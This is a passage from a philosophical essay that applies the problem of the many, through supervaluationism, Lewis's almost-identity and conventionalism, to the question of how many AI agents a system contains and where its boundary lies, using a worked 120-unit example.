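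The proof that there are four individuals takes the four fronts as given. If one counts every lineage made of qualifying regions, four is still a conjecture. The second theorem applies only at steps that are large powers of two, and computer checks on small parents found more candidates at other times. For a parent of side 4, four squares of the parent's size usually determined it, but at steps 12 and 20 sixteen did. For parents of side 2 and 3, the checks allowed any connected shape of the parent's size. They found exactly four at the powers of two tested and more at other times, some of which overlapped a front.

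The count also depends on the requirement that regions be connected. The outer halves of the eastern and western fronts together have about the parent's size and determine the parent exactly, so only this requirement stops the pair from counting as a descendant.

The theorem also doesn't determine which region is the parent. A pattern that fills a square of side *q* also lies in a square of side *q* + 1 with a blank margin, and the theorem applies to both. Doubrovinski proposes a further test, which checks whether changes just outside a region affect its descendants, but proves that under the parity rule the test gives the same result for every region of the same shape, wherever it lies. Doubrovinski therefore keeps all possible starting regions, nested inside one another, and follows the descendants of each.

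## One agent with an indeterminate boundary

None of these methods singles out one candidate, but supervaluationists hold that there can still be exactly one agent. On their view, the indeterminacy lies in the word "agent" rather than in the system itself. People use the word without having decided exactly where an agent stops.

Lewis calls this semantic indecision. Nobody ever chose one precise collection of droplets as the meaning of "that cloud", and it would have been pointless to try. This indecision does little harm, because what people want to say is often true on any of the possible meanings. For example, someone who says that a famous architect designed Fred's house may never have considered whether "house" includes the attached garage. If the architect designed both, the remark is true either way.

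A statement is supertrue if it is true on every admissible sharpening, superfalse if it is false on every one, and neither true nor false if it is true on some and false on others. An admissible sharpening must respect a word's settled uses and preserve links between unclear cases. For example, it can't count one pile of sand as a heap without also counting a slightly larger pile. For clouds and agents, the crucial link is an overlap rule, which says that two candidates that massively overlap can't both be clouds or both be agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on work by the philosopher Theodore Sider, suggests that this rule is part of what "cloud" means.

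It is settled that there is an agent here, so at least one candidate is an agent on every sharpening, and the overlap rule excludes a second. "There is exactly one agent" is therefore supertrue, even though which candidate is the agent varies between sharpenings. The philosophers Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin used this result to answer Unger's demand for a selection principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The lack of such a principle shows that no candidate is definitely the cloud, but not that there are many clouds or none.

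One could instead say that the agent itself is a vague object, distinct from all the precise candidates. Lewis objects that this adds an object without removing any. The precise cat-candidates still purr and would still make good pets, so adding one vague cat to the 1,001 precise ones would make 1,002 cats.

### Keeping "that" and "agent" in step

Someone who points at the system and says "That is an agent" seems to say something true, even though it is undecided which candidate "that" refers to and which one "agent" applies to. If the two words could pick out different candidates on the same sharpening, the statement would be false on that sharpening. Weatherson (2003), in *Many Many Problems*, explains why this does not happen.

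The explanation uses an idea that Lewis developed for a different problem. The way people use "plus" doesn't rule out that it means "quus", an invented operation that gives the ordinary sum for small numbers and 5 for large ones. Lewis answered that some meanings are more natural than others, and that when usage fits more than one meaning, the word has the more natural one. But naturalness can't settle which of several candidates a word refers to when the candidates almost coincide, because none of them is more natural than the rest. "More natural than" is therefore only a partial ordering, which ranks a cloud above the region of space a mile overhead but leaves the candidate clouds unranked.

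On Weatherson's account, each sharpening completes this ordering by keeping all the existing rankings and adding arbitrary ones until no two candidates are tied. "That" then refers to the highest-ranked candidate in the direction of pointing, and "agent" applies to the same candidate, because a single ranking fixes the meaning of both words.

This fits well with formal scores. Suppose one candidate counts as more natural than another when its score is higher by more than the tolerance. Then the candidates that can come top of some completed ranking are exactly those in the near-optimal set, since no other candidate outscores them by more than the tolerance.

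The account also answers an objection by the philosopher Stephen Schiffer. Alice points and says she first danced the rumba there. Later Bob points the same way and says that Alice said she first danced the rumba there. Bob's report seems true. Schiffer argues that supervaluationists cannot count it as true, because Alice would have to have said this of each of a huge number of precise places. Weatherson replies that a sharpening gives a meaning to every word anyone utters, not just to the words of one sentence. On each sharpening, Alice's "there" and Bob's "there" refer to the same precise place, so Bob's report is supertrue.

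Independent evidence supports sharpening everything at once. Alice would have contradicted herself if she had later pointed the same way and denied ever dancing there. Sharpening each sentence separately could not explain this contradiction, since her earlier sentence and her denial might each be neither true nor false.

McGee and McLaughlin raised a similar problem about beliefs. They imagine an atom, Sparky, at the foot of Kilimanjaro, and a man, Ralph, who has a belief about the mountain. Nothing in Ralph's mind or surroundings could make the belief concern the candidate that includes Sparky rather than the one that leaves it out. Weatherson solves this by letting sharpenings fix the content of beliefs as well as words. Each sharpening then makes Ralph's belief concern the same candidate that "Kilimanjaro" names. The drawback is that there is no precise object that the belief is definitely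 about.

### From a million candidates to a count

The supervaluationist response can be turned into a procedure for counting agents:

1. Calculate the boundary scores, choose a tolerance and take the near-optimal set.
2. Put candidates that massively overlap into the same group.
3. Let each sharpening pick exactly one candidate from each group as an agent.
4. If every sharpening gives the same number of agents, report that number. Otherwise, report the lowest and highest numbers as a range.

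*The Sorites Meets the Many* (Mena 2014) offers the closest model for this in the philosophical literature. It also sorts candidates into groups that share most of their parts. Its exclusion principle allows at most one mountain per group and is the same on every sharpening. Each sharpening has its own selection principle, which determines which candidate is the mountain.

In the 120-unit example, a tolerance of 0.024 bits gives a near-optimal set of 1,048,576 candidates. They all share the 100 core units, so they form one group, and each candidate is the agent on one sharpening. The procedure gives these verdicts:

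| Statement | Sharpenings that make it true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| There is exactly one agent | 1,048,576 | True |
| Core unit 7 belongs to the agent | 1,048,576 | True |
| The agent has between 100 and 120 units | 1,048,576 | True |
| Fringe unit 7 belongs to the agent | 524,288 | Neither true nor false |
| The agent has exactly 110 units | 184,756 | Neither true nor false |

The verdict on fringe unit 7 matches Lewis's verdict on a loose hair on the cat. He says that "The cat on the mat includes hair 17" has no definite truth value, and he thinks that result is hard to get without supervaluations.

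The procedure gives a range of counts when it is unclear whether a whole group is an agent. Suppose a small script on another machine restarts the main system whenever it crashes, and the script is a borderline case of an agent. Some sharpenings count it and others don't, so step 3 has to let a sharpening leave out a borderline group. The procedure then gives a count of one or two agents. Mena calls this sorites indeterminacy, because it concerns how agent-like something must be to count as an agent. The unclear boundary of the main system is selection indeterminacy, which concerns which of several nearly equal candidates to pick. As long as the groups are cleanly separated, selection indeterminacy never changes the count.

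When there may be more than one agent, the tolerance in step 1 should apply within each group. Otherwise, a clear agent with a low score would drop out of the near-optimal set because another agent scored higher. The procedure also can't correct a bad score. Since A* can't separate two unrelated systems, the procedure would report one agent where most people would see two.

Even with a better score, two exact copies of the system would raise the question of whether their boundaries have to match, which Weatherson discusses for coins. If two coins in an exhibition were perfect duplicates, a sharpening would presumably have to give them matching boundaries. Two copies of the 120-unit system would have about a trillion sharpenings if their boundaries could vary independently but only 1,048,576 if they had to match, and the number of agents would be two in both cases.

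### A vague tolerance

Lewis notes that the range of admissible interpretations depends on context and is "itself somewhat indeterminate". The same is true of the tolerance, since nothing in the meaning of "agent" makes 0.002 bits a better choice than 0.003.

The choice of tolerance affects whether a fringe unit definitely belongs to the agent. With any tolerance below 0.00116 bits, the only candidate left is the one with all 120 units, so "Fringe unit 7 belongs to the agent" is true. At 0.002 bits the sentence is true on 20 of 21 sharpenings, and at 0.01 bits on 169,766 of 263,950. At both of these tolerances it is neither true nor false, because supervaluationists count a sentence as true only if it is true on every sharpening. Someone who can't decide between tolerances of 0.001 and 0.002 bits therefore can't decide whether fringe unit 7 definitely belongs to the agent or is a borderline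 part.

One could apply the same method again and ask what is true on every reasonable tolerance, but "reasonable" is vague too, so the same problem would recur. The count of agents is much less sensitive to the choice of tolerance. It is one at every tolerance in the earlier table, from 0 to 0.919 bits. Two candidates with no units in common could both qualify only at a tolerance of about 46 bits, half the best score, although candidates would no longer share almost all their parts at tolerances well below that.

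Context can narrow the range of candidates, but rarely to a single one. Smith and Brogaard (2000), in *A Unified Theory of Truth and Reference*, give the example of a man who drains his glass and says "This glass is empty". His statement is supertrue, because in that context traces of water and soap don't count as separate from the glass. The same statement would be superfalse if a hygiene inspector with a microscope made it. Similarly, an engineer looking for a leaked password might have to treat log files as separate things, while a customer could ignore them.

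### Where the overlap rule comes from

The procedure's count is the number of groups, at least when every group clearly contains an agent, so nobody needs to list a million sharpenings to find it. The count therefore depends mostly on the overlap rule, and critics complain that this rule assumes what it was supposed to explain. The question was why there is one cloud and not millions, and the answer seems to be that clouds are not allowed to overlap massively.

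The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two replies. The first is that we already know there is a single cloud, so a theory only has to make sense of that. The philosopher Rosanna Keefe defends supervaluationism in this spirit, as the best explanation of how we talk. The second is that the rule is part of the meaning of the word, just as the rule about larger piles is part of the meaning of "heap". Both replies are reasonable for someone who agrees that there is one cloud, but they give someone who doubts it little reason to change their mind.

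A boundary score doesn't supply the missing reason. The core's A* is 91.921 bits whether or not the core plus fringe unit 7 is also an agent. Weatherson uses Sider's term "coin*" for anything that meets every condition for being a coin except that of not massively overlapping another coin. At best, a boundary score identifies agents* in the same sense, and in the example it identifies over a million of them.

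Some formal methods prevent overlap. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm gives each element one label at a time, and methods that divide a network into groups usually put each node in only one. But the designers of these methods built in that rule rather than discovering it in the data. Reporting only the highest-scoring candidate also gives a count of one, but it would do so even if the system contained two completely separate agents.

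The user therefore has to add the overlap rule and justify it by how people use the word "agent". People fairly consistently speak as if an extra line of notes doesn't create a second agent. They are less consistent about larger differences, such as the difference between an orchestrator and the whole system that contains it.

The user also has to decide how much overlap counts as massive. The bare core and the full set of 120 units share 83% of the units that either contains, so a rule that applied only above 90% would let a sharpening count them as two agents. If we measured overlap by contribution to the score instead of by number of units, the two would share more than 99.9%. In reply to a similar complaint, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that we can't state exactly what knowledge is either, and we don't conclude that nobody knows anything. This reply is a fair defence of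 the word "cloud", but an engineer who wants a number from the procedure must still choose a measure and a threshold.

### True statements without true examples

Supervaluationism makes "Something here is an agent" true, although no candidate is definitely an agent. Lewis admits that this is peculiar but compares it to a familiar kind of debt, in which someone has promised a neighbour a horse without settling which one. In practice the peculiarity matters only when someone needs the exact boundary. Stopping all 120 units certainly stops the agent, whichever candidate it is, but nobody could definitely carry out an order to stop only the agent.

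Supervaluationists also seem unable to state the puzzle, an oddity Lewis credits to remarks by Saul Kripke. The puzzle began with the claim that all the candidates are equally good clouds. But on every sharpening only one candidate is a cloud, so the claim is superfalse. Lewis replies that supervaluation is a default that listeners drop when it would turn a sensible remark into nonsense.

Merlo complains in *Multiple Reference and Vague Objects* that Lewis doesn't say when to drop it. "Kilimanjaro has no precise number of atoms" sounds true, but it is false on every sharpening, because each candidate has a precise number. One repair is to take the sentence to mean that no number is definitely the number of Kilimanjaro's atoms, which is supertrue. Yet it remains supertrue that Kilimanjaro is something with a precise number of atoms. It is also false that Sparky is a borderline part of anything,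 since Sparky is definitely part of some candidates and definitely not part of the others. Merlo doesn't consider these problems fatal, but they limit how much ordinary talk supervaluationists can preserve. For the 120-unit example, it is safer to report that the agent has between 100 and 120 units and that nothing settles the exact number.

Identifying truth with supertruth also conflicts with the seemingly trivial principle that "Fringe unit 7 belongs to the agent" is true if and only if fringe unit 7 belongs to the agent. The unit belongs to the agent on only half of the sharpenings, so the quoted sentence is not supertrue, and therefore not true. The principle then fails on the sharpenings where the unit does belong. Sud (2018), in *Plurivaluationism, supersententialism and the problem of the many languages*, treats this as a reason to prefer a rival theory, on which a vague sentence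 has many precise meanings at once. The problem weighs against supervaluationism as a general theory of truth, but it does not affect the count of agents, which is the same on every sharpening.

Weatherson defends supervaluationism against its critics but does not believe that it is "quite true". Weatherson argues that the defence is still useful because it also works for other theories that keep classical logic and treat vagueness as a feature of words and thoughts rather than of objects.

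### Arbitrary sharpenings

If one thing is a coin and another is not, there should be a principled difference between them. But on any given sharpening, a coin may differ from a non-coin by a single atom. In *Supervaluations and the problem of the many*, McKinnon (2002) argues that supervaluationism therefore fails, and that similar considerations count against the view that there is one exact but unknown boundary.

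Weatherson reconstructs the argument as a dilemma for supervaluationists. If they allow only sharpenings that follow some principle, such as always choosing the heaviest candidate, there are too few sharpenings to account for all the indeterminacy we find. If they also allow arbitrary sharpenings, they give up the conviction that coins differ from non-coins in a principled way.

Weatherson replies that physical differences don't separate coins from non-coins. A Boston subway token looks more like an American penny than a seven-sided British 20p piece does, but the token is not a coin. The penny is a coin because someone made it to serve as money. Each sharpening also settles what the maker's intention was about, so it makes exactly one candidate the thing the maker intended as a coin. Every sharpening therefore has a principled reason for selecting its candidate. This reply doesn't extend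 to mountains, which have no maker, but Weatherson thinks mountains don't require a principled difference. If it is unclear whether two peaks are two mountains or one, there may be no principled reason why a single peak is or is not a mountain.

Weatherson's reply may not suit AI systems, even though they are artefacts. The makers of an AI agent may have had no view about whether its cache was part of it, and the sharpenings would then settle by stipulation what the makers meant.

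The 120-unit example suggests a simpler reply. The fringe units are interchangeable, so a sharpening that includes unit 7 but not unit 8 is arbitrary. If we allow only sharpenings that treat interchangeable units alike, two of the 1,048,576 remain: the core alone and all 120 units. Each still gives exactly one agent, and it is still neither true nor false that fringe unit 7 belongs to it. The reply wouldn't work if the only candidates were Unger's swapped pair, because each includes one droplet and leaves out an equivalent one.

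The philosopher Thomas Sattig, who raised a similar objection about mountains, avoids arbitrary choices by identifying the mountain with the largest combination of candidates. On this approach, the agent would include all 120 units. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, what counts as a candidate is also vague and somewhat arbitrary, so some arbitrariness probably remains on any view. The encyclopedia suggests that supervaluationists can instead give a principled explanation of why some sharpenings are admissible and others are not.

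### Is anything definitely an agent?

The most damaging objection, from Williams's *An Argument for the Many* (2005), is to the supervaluationist explanation of the sorites paradox. A row of peaks and hills could run from Kilimanjaro down to Glastonbury Tor, a small English hill, with each at most ten metres lower than the one before. Classical logic implies that somewhere in the row a mountain stands next to a non-mountain, which people find hard to believe. Keefe's explanation is that they confuse "Definitely, there is a sharp cut-off" with "There is something that is definitely the sharp cut-off". The second statement is false because different sharpenings put the cut-off in different places.

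If people generally make this confusion, they should also reject "There is a mountain", since no Kilimanjaro candidate is definitely a mountain. Yet everyone accepts it. Keefe's explanation also wrongly predicts that people will react in the same way to the long row and to a row containing only Kilimanjaro and Glastonbury Tor. Neither row contains a candidate that is definitely a mountain, but people readily agree that the short row has a mountain next to a non-mountain.

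Jones replies that supervaluationists should drop the confusion hypothesis and explain the sorites differently. Mena tries to keep it by proposing that our intuitions follow groups of candidates instead of individual candidates. The Kilimanjaro group definitely contains a mountain and the Glastonbury Tor group definitely does not, so the short row has a definite cut-off between groups. In the long row, the cut-off does not definitely fall between any particular pair of neighbouring groups. Mena's proposal gives the right answer for both rows. It also suits agents, because it lets us say that a group definitely contains exactly one agent without saying which candidate it is. But Mena warns against counting candidates that belong to a group with a mountain in it, because every Kilimanjaro candidate belongs to one.

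Williams would rather give up the overlap rule. If every good candidate is a mountain on every sharpening, then many things are definitely mountains, and Keefe's explanation of the sorites works again. The drawback is that, strictly speaking, Scotland then has billions of mountains.

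## Many agents where there seemed to be one

Williams's proposal to drop the overlap rule can also be applied to agents. Every good enough candidate then counts as an agent, so with a tolerance of 0.024 bits the 120-unit example contains 1,048,576 agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the over-population solution. Accepting it means rejecting the second of the puzzle's five claims, that there is at most one agent here.

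Counting every candidate as an agent is attractive because we don't have to explain why only one qualifies. The candidates differ only by bits that affect nothing, so if one is an agent, it is hard to see what the others lack. We can also accept the output of formal methods as it stands. Krakauer and colleagues let individuals contain other individuals, as cells contain organelles, so a long list of overlapping individuals need not mean that their method has failed. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* mentions the even more liberal option of treating every pattern as an entity. For the bit that stays at 0 for 20 moments, this would add only the 20 single moments to the 1,048,555 entities that already pass Biehl's test.

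Some arbitrariness remains, because someone has to set the tolerance for what counts as good enough. Raising the tolerance increases the number of agents from one to over a million, whereas the supervaluationist count stayed at one.

Jones raises a harder problem about a cat whose edges become fuzzier over time, and it also applies to agents. Suppose the example system starts without logs, so the core is the only candidate, and begins writing its 20 fringe bits an hour later. Writing a log isn't the kind of change that creates an agent, so all million agents must have existed from the start, exactly coinciding. Now suppose someone had switched the system off after half an hour. Either a million agents were running anyway, only because logs might have followed, or the number of agents in that half-hour depends on what happened afterwards. Someone who believes that things have parts in time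 can accept the second option. Two roads that share a stretch before they fork are two roads along that stretch only because of where they go later, and agents could share their early stages in the same way.

### Counting the many as one

Lewis accepts that, strictly speaking, there may be many clouds, but still wants a good sense in which there is one. Logicians usually translate "There is one cloud" as "Something is a cloud, and every cloud is identical to it", which is false if there are many. Lewis replaces strict identity with almost-identity, meaning very extensive overlap:

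There is a cloud, and every cloud is almost identical to it.

The same formula works for agents. Using it means rejecting the puzzle's fifth claim, that if agents are not identical, there are at least two of them. The second claim can then be true in ordinary talk.

People sometimes count things as one even when they aren't strictly identical. Lewis imagines an infirm man who asks how many roads he must cross. The Chester A. Arthur Parkway and Route 137 merge for a short stretch. If he crosses there, he crosses both, but the useful answer is "one". The two roads are strictly identical along that stretch, because they consist of the same piece of road. Lewis objects that Geach's relation "same cat" has no such link to strict identity, whereas almost-identity does, because things that overlap have some parts strictly in common.

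Many philosophers treat people the same way. A review of Hudson's *A Materialist Metaphysics of the Human Person* (2001) in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* reports that most philosophers who believe in temporal parts accept that there are many people where there seems to be one, and count them as one for everyday purposes. On their view, "I am alone in the house" means only that everyone in the house shares the speaker's thoughts.

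Lewis calls the ordinary count "almost true" and, in most contexts, "true enough". Hawley, in *Almost Identical, Almost Innocent*, points out that this could mean two things. "There is one cat" might be false but acceptable in casual talk, or it might be true in casual talk and false only under stricter standards. The second reading suits an engineer better, because they could then truthfully report that a system contains one agent, as long as they stated the standard.

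Almost-identity works less well for other sentences. "The agent includes fringe unit 7" should have no definite truth value. One translation is "Some agent is almost identical to every agent, and it includes unit 7". This is true if all the candidates count as almost identical, because the full set of 120 units is then almost identical to every candidate and includes unit 7. Another is "Some agent is almost identical to every agent, and every agent includes unit 7", which is false because the bare core does not include unit 7. The two translations are equivalent under strict identity.

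Lewis therefore uses supervaluations again, which leave the sentence undecided, and recommends combining the two solutions. In casual talk, "cat" usually applies to only one candidate under each way of making the word precise. When people attend to the many candidates, "cat" applies to all of them, but there is still one cat in a sense, because the candidates are almost identical. Jones objects that Lewis gives no workable account of which features of a context switch the word from one use to the other.

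### A threshold and a grouping rule

Lewis deliberately leaves open how much overlap almost-identity requires. To get a number, we can define the overlap of two candidates A and B as the parts they share divided by all the parts that either contains:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Two candidates match if their overlap reaches a chosen threshold. In the 120-unit example, no two candidates overlap by less than the bare core and the full set, which share 100 of 120 units, or 83%. With a threshold of 80%, every candidate matches every other, and Lewis's formula gives one agent. (A rule that counted two agents only when they had no parts in common would also give one.)

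With a threshold of 90%, the core no longer matches the full set, but the core plus ten fringe units matches both. It shares 100 of 110 units with the core (91%) and 110 of 120 with the full set (92%). Almost-identity is therefore not transitive, because A can match B and B can match C without A matching C.

This can make the count contradictory. Suppose these three candidates were the only agents. The middle one nearly coincides with all of them, so by Lewis's formula there is exactly one agent. But as Jones states the rule for larger numbers, there are at least *n* cats if there are *n* cats, no two of which nearly coincide. The core and the full set do not nearly coincide, so by the same rule applied to agents, there are at least two.

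With all million candidates present, Lewis's formula is false at 90%. Every candidate has an opposite, which contains exactly the fringe units that it lacks, and the two share only 100 of 120 units. No candidate matches all the others, so there is not exactly one agent, and we need a grouping rule to find out how many there are. Two simple rules are:

- *Chains.* Two candidates belong to the same group if a chain of matches connects them. The count is the number of groups.
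- *Separation.* The count is the largest number of candidates of which no two match.

They give these counts:

| Threshold | Chains | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1 |
| 85% | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 6 |
| 99.5% | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

If matching requires 90% agreement, two candidates fail to match only if they disagree about at least 12 of the 20 fringe units. At most six candidates can all fail to match one another. There are exactly 20 ways to choose three of six candidates, so we can assign each fringe unit to a different trio. Any two candidates then disagree about 12 units and agree about 104 of the 116, just under 90%. Seven candidates form 21 pairs, which would need 252 disagreements. Each fringe unit produces at most 12, by splitting the candidates into three and four, so all 20 produce at most 240.

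Nothing in the system corresponds to these six agents, and many other sets of six would do equally well. The chain rule looks better here because it gives one agent at every threshold up to 99%. This answer is very robust by a standard like that of Doubrovinski, who also links things by chains of small steps.

But as Lewis warns, a long chain of almost-identical things can connect two things that share no parts. If we divide A* by size, as Rajpal and colleagues do, all non-empty subsets of the core tie for first place. The first 50 core units and the last 50 have none in common, but we can turn one set into the other with 50 swaps of one unit each. Consecutive sets overlap by 49/51, or 96%, so the chain rule would count the two halves as one agent.

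The two rules agree when candidates form tight, well-separated clusters. There is then a single threshold such that candidates in the same cluster always overlap by more than it and candidates in different clusters always overlap by less. At that threshold, almost-identity is transitive among the candidates, as Lewis hopes it is among the cats, and both rules give the number of clusters. Without such clusters, the count depends partly on which rule is used.

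The definition of overlap also counts all parts equally. Hawley compares two objects that differ in one large part with two that differ in two tiny parts. The first pair has more of its parts in common, but the second looks more like a single thing. How we divide a system into parts matters for the same reason. If the 20 fringe bits count as one log file, only two candidates remain, the core with the file and the core without it. They share 100 of 101 parts, so at 90% we count one agent instead of six.

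*Almost One, Overlap and Function* (2015) argues that we should count by overlap in function instead. Two houses that shared a wall making up 95% of their space would still be two houses, because each would provide separate shelter. AI systems strengthen this argument, since two instances on one server can use the same stored copy of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) while working on unrelated tasks for different customers. The instances may share most of their memory, but few people would call them one agent. In the 120-unit example, the fringe does nothing for the core, so all the candidates perform the same function and count as one without any threshold for shared parts.

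### Strict counting and free action

Hudson objects that people also know how to count by strict identity, and that when they do, they still seem to find one cloud. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests two replies. Perhaps "one" seems right only because it is the normal answer, which Lewis's account already accommodates. Or perhaps a strict count should give millions, since people count strictly only when doing metaphysics, where the argument for millions has some force.

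The second reply is more convincing for agents than for clouds, because few people have firm intuitions about the strict number of agents in a collection of files and processes. Lewis sees no harm in admitting that in some sense there are many cats, as long as there is also a good and natural sense in which there is one.

Another objection, which Hudson calls the threat of "many-brothers determinism" in *A Materialist Metaphysics of the Human Person*, concerns freedom. Suppose millions of people almost coincide where we see only Charlie, and one of them freely raises an arm. The others must raise theirs too. Hudson proposes that if one person's free act entails that a second person does something, the second does not do it freely. Then at most one of the millions is free, and since nothing singles that one out, none of them is. Jones adds that if only one were free, even the most careful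 court would unjustly punish millions of people whenever it punished a murderer.

Hudson's principle is plausible for people with separate bodies, because one person could guarantee another's act only by controlling them in some way. The people around Charlie share an arm and almost all of a brain, so none of them controls the others from outside. Jones notes that the principle already needs an exception for God, who freely allows each free human act. An exception for people who choose with the same parts seems no less reasonable.

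Hudson's own solution has stranger consequences. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hudson holds that the people in a swapped pair, like Unger's two clouds, are one person who has different parts in different places at the same time. For nested candidates, such as the core and the full set, he instead holds that no thinker is part of another, and that a thinker is the largest collection of suitably connected parts that support thought. In the 120-unit example, this might well select the core. But the reviewer argues that the largest collection of parts that support feeling would be different, because people can feel before they can think. The thing that thinks would then never be the thing that feels, which the reviewer finds harder to believe than a vast number of thinkers with the same thoughts.

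### Thinking about one of a million

Hudson also asks how anyone could refer to just one of the many, or speak privately to one son without addressing all his near-duplicates. If Alice looks at Tibbles and thinks "That is ginger", her eyes, attention and past dealings with the cat connect her equally well to every candidate, so it seems she is not thinking about any particular cat.

Openshaw, in *Thinking about Many*, replies that a single thought can have many contents. Nothing about Alice's situation selects one interpretation of "that", so her thought has a content for each equally good interpretation, and each content makes it a thought about exactly one cat. She does not have to tell these contents apart. They will nearly always be true or false together, because what she can see does not depend on a single particle. They would differ in truth value only for a thought such as "That has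 a mass of 3038.14845 grams".

This differs from thinking about the cats as a group, because "that" refers to just one cat on each interpretation. "That is a single cat" is therefore true. Alice can also validly infer from "That is ginger" and "That is a cat" that something is a ginger cat, because on each interpretation "that" refers to the same cat in both premises.

Openshaw reverses both supervaluationist verdicts: Alice is definitely thinking about each of many cats, and "There is exactly one cat" is strictly false. Openshaw claims only that we could still think about the many cats if they existed, not that they do. The account also applies to thoughts about places. When Alice thinks "there" about a spot on the floor, a great many slightly different places fit the thought equally well, and it is much harder to deny that all of those places exist than to deny that all of the cats do.

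Openshaw considers the objection that thinking about a thing requires being able to pick it out, and replies that Alice can distinguish each candidate from the mat and the lamp, though not from the other candidates. A case from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe strengthens the objection. A viewer looks through a stereoscope at two matchboxes that appear to be one. If Alice can think about each of many cats, it might seem that the viewer can think about each matchbox. Openshaw does not wholly reject that conclusion, but points to a difference. If the viewer reaches for "that matchbox", at most one of the boxes will be in the right place, which reveals the trick, whereas Alice strokes every candidate when she strokes Tibbles.

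An operator who orders "Stop that agent" is in Alice's position. The order has a million contents, but stopping the core units stops every candidate from acting. The differences between the contents matter only if the order must also cover the logs.

### Goals, choices and games

We usually infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, and near-coincident agents behave alike, so if one of them is trying to finish a customer's report, they all are. But goals that refer to the agent itself can differ. If the system aims to preserve all its own parts, deleting fringe unit 7 defeats that aim for the 524,288 candidates that include the unit, but not for the others. This conflict of interest cannot affect what the system does, because the fringe has no influence on the core.

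Unger thinks that real choice is a reason to doubt that there are many people where there seems to be one. In his experiment, as Jones reports it, you imagine either a blue sphere or a red cube, with no prior leaning towards either, and write down which. If millions of near-coincident people in one chair could really choose, their answers would differ, but they always agree. Unger considers three explanations: the many lack real choice, they agree by luck, or each chooser is a simple non-physical being. He prefers the third. Jones adds a fourth, that near-coincident choosers are physically unable to choose differently, and thinks it may be the most attractive. Jones's explanation fits the 120-unit example, where any choice would have to take place in the core that all the candidates share.

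Cooperation needs more independence than near-coincident agents have. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Near-coincident players must act alike, so they can reach only two of the four outcomes. The usual argument for defecting fails because neither can defect while the other cooperates. For the same reason, it would be misleading to call it cooperation when they make the single decision that produces the better outcome. Exact copies on separate machines may also act alike, but someone could alter one copy and leave the other unchanged.

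We can use game theory to predict what near-coincident agents will do without counting them separately. A million separate players with two options each would have 2 to the power of a million combinations of choices, but near-coincident players have only two because they all choose the same option. A model with a single player already covers both.

The count does matter when a rule gives something to each agent. If every agent on a shared server received an equal slice of computing time, a strict count would give the example system 1,048,576 slices, and one more log bit of the same kind would double that number. The server's owner would have to count by almost-identity or function to avoid rewarding people for keeping logs. Whether overlapping minds should count separately in moral decisions is a further question. A second player is necessary when two candidates differ in a part that can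 make its own choices, such as a sub-agent that could refuse the orchestrator's request.

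## A boundary fixed by purpose or agreement

The server's owner could also decree that, for dividing up computing time, an agent is a core and logs don't count. People plainly create some boundaries this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on boundaries gives the example of Wyoming, whose border follows no physical discontinuity. People drew that border, and there was no earlier one that they could have gotten wrong.

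Conventionalists hold that what counts as a person, or an agent, depends on human choices in a similar way. Their view comes in three strengths:

- *Selection.* All the candidates exist whatever anyone decides, and convention determines which of them the word "agent" refers to.
- *Framing.* Whether a system is an agent at all depends on a choice about how to describe it.
- *Creation.* People's practices bring the agent itself into existence.

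All three can supply the selection principle Unger demands. A decision can single out one candidate even though nothing in the system does, so it no longer follows that if one candidate makes up an agent, they all do.

### Choosing what the word refers to

Convention matters in a trivial sense. If English speakers used "agent" for teapots, "This server contains an agent" would be false, but nothing on the server would be different. Einheuser (2003), in *Conventionalism*, calls this linguistic conventionalism and points out that it holds for every subject, since any word could have meant something else. The selection view is more interesting if it also explains how a word comes to refer to a sensible candidate among so many.

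Kovacs's *Self-made People* (2016) explains how "I" can refer to a whole person rather than to a part of them. All of a person except the nose includes a working brain, so this noseless part seems to think whatever the person thinks. If it thinks "I have a nose", it is apparently wrong, and nobody can tell by introspection that they are the person and not the noseless part. Kovacs proposes that "I" works rather like "here". Someone who sees a cup on the table beside them and says "The cup is here" can intend "here" to cover the table as well as their chair, which makes the remark true. Similarly, "I" refers to whichever candidate best fits the beliefs people nearby express with "I". When the noseless part thinks "I have a nose", the thought is therefore about the whole person, and it is true.

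On Kovacs's view, beliefs that rest on ignorance don't affect which parts a person has, so someone who hallucinates the loss of an arm still has the arm. But if someone knows all the relevant facts and consistently does not regard a leg as part of themselves, then on this view the leg is not part of them. Kovacs accepts this consequence, though many people would take it as a reason to reject the view.

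Kovacs does not offer this as a solution to the problem of the many. Nobody has beliefs about a particular electron at the tip of a loose hair, so many candidates fit a person's beliefs equally well. Kovacs allows for such ties and says only that each of us is one of the best candidates.

The same limit applies to agents. The way operators talk may settle whether "the agent" includes a whole log file, but it has not settled whether it includes fringe unit 7. Conventionalists can treat the remaining candidates as supervaluationists do, or stipulate a boundary. Stipulating one would be pointless for a cloud, as Lewis says, but it is easy for software, because an engineer can list the files and processes that count as part of the agent.

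### Frames for agency

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further than selection. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and adapt four conditions for it from earlier work by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that nobody can check these conditions without first making four choices, which together form a reference frame:

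1. A boundary between what is inside the agent and what is outside.
2. A reference object, such as a set of causal variables, for deciding whether the system causes its own actions.
3. A principle for distinguishing meaningful goals from trivial ones.
4. A decision about which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person wielding a stick, which we may treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The computer scientist Nan Jiang discusses a learning algorithm that processes its observations with a neural network. The agent's boundary could enclose all the network's layers and the random number generator, or only the last few layers. Quantities such as the optimal policy, the best rule for choosing actions, can change with this choice.

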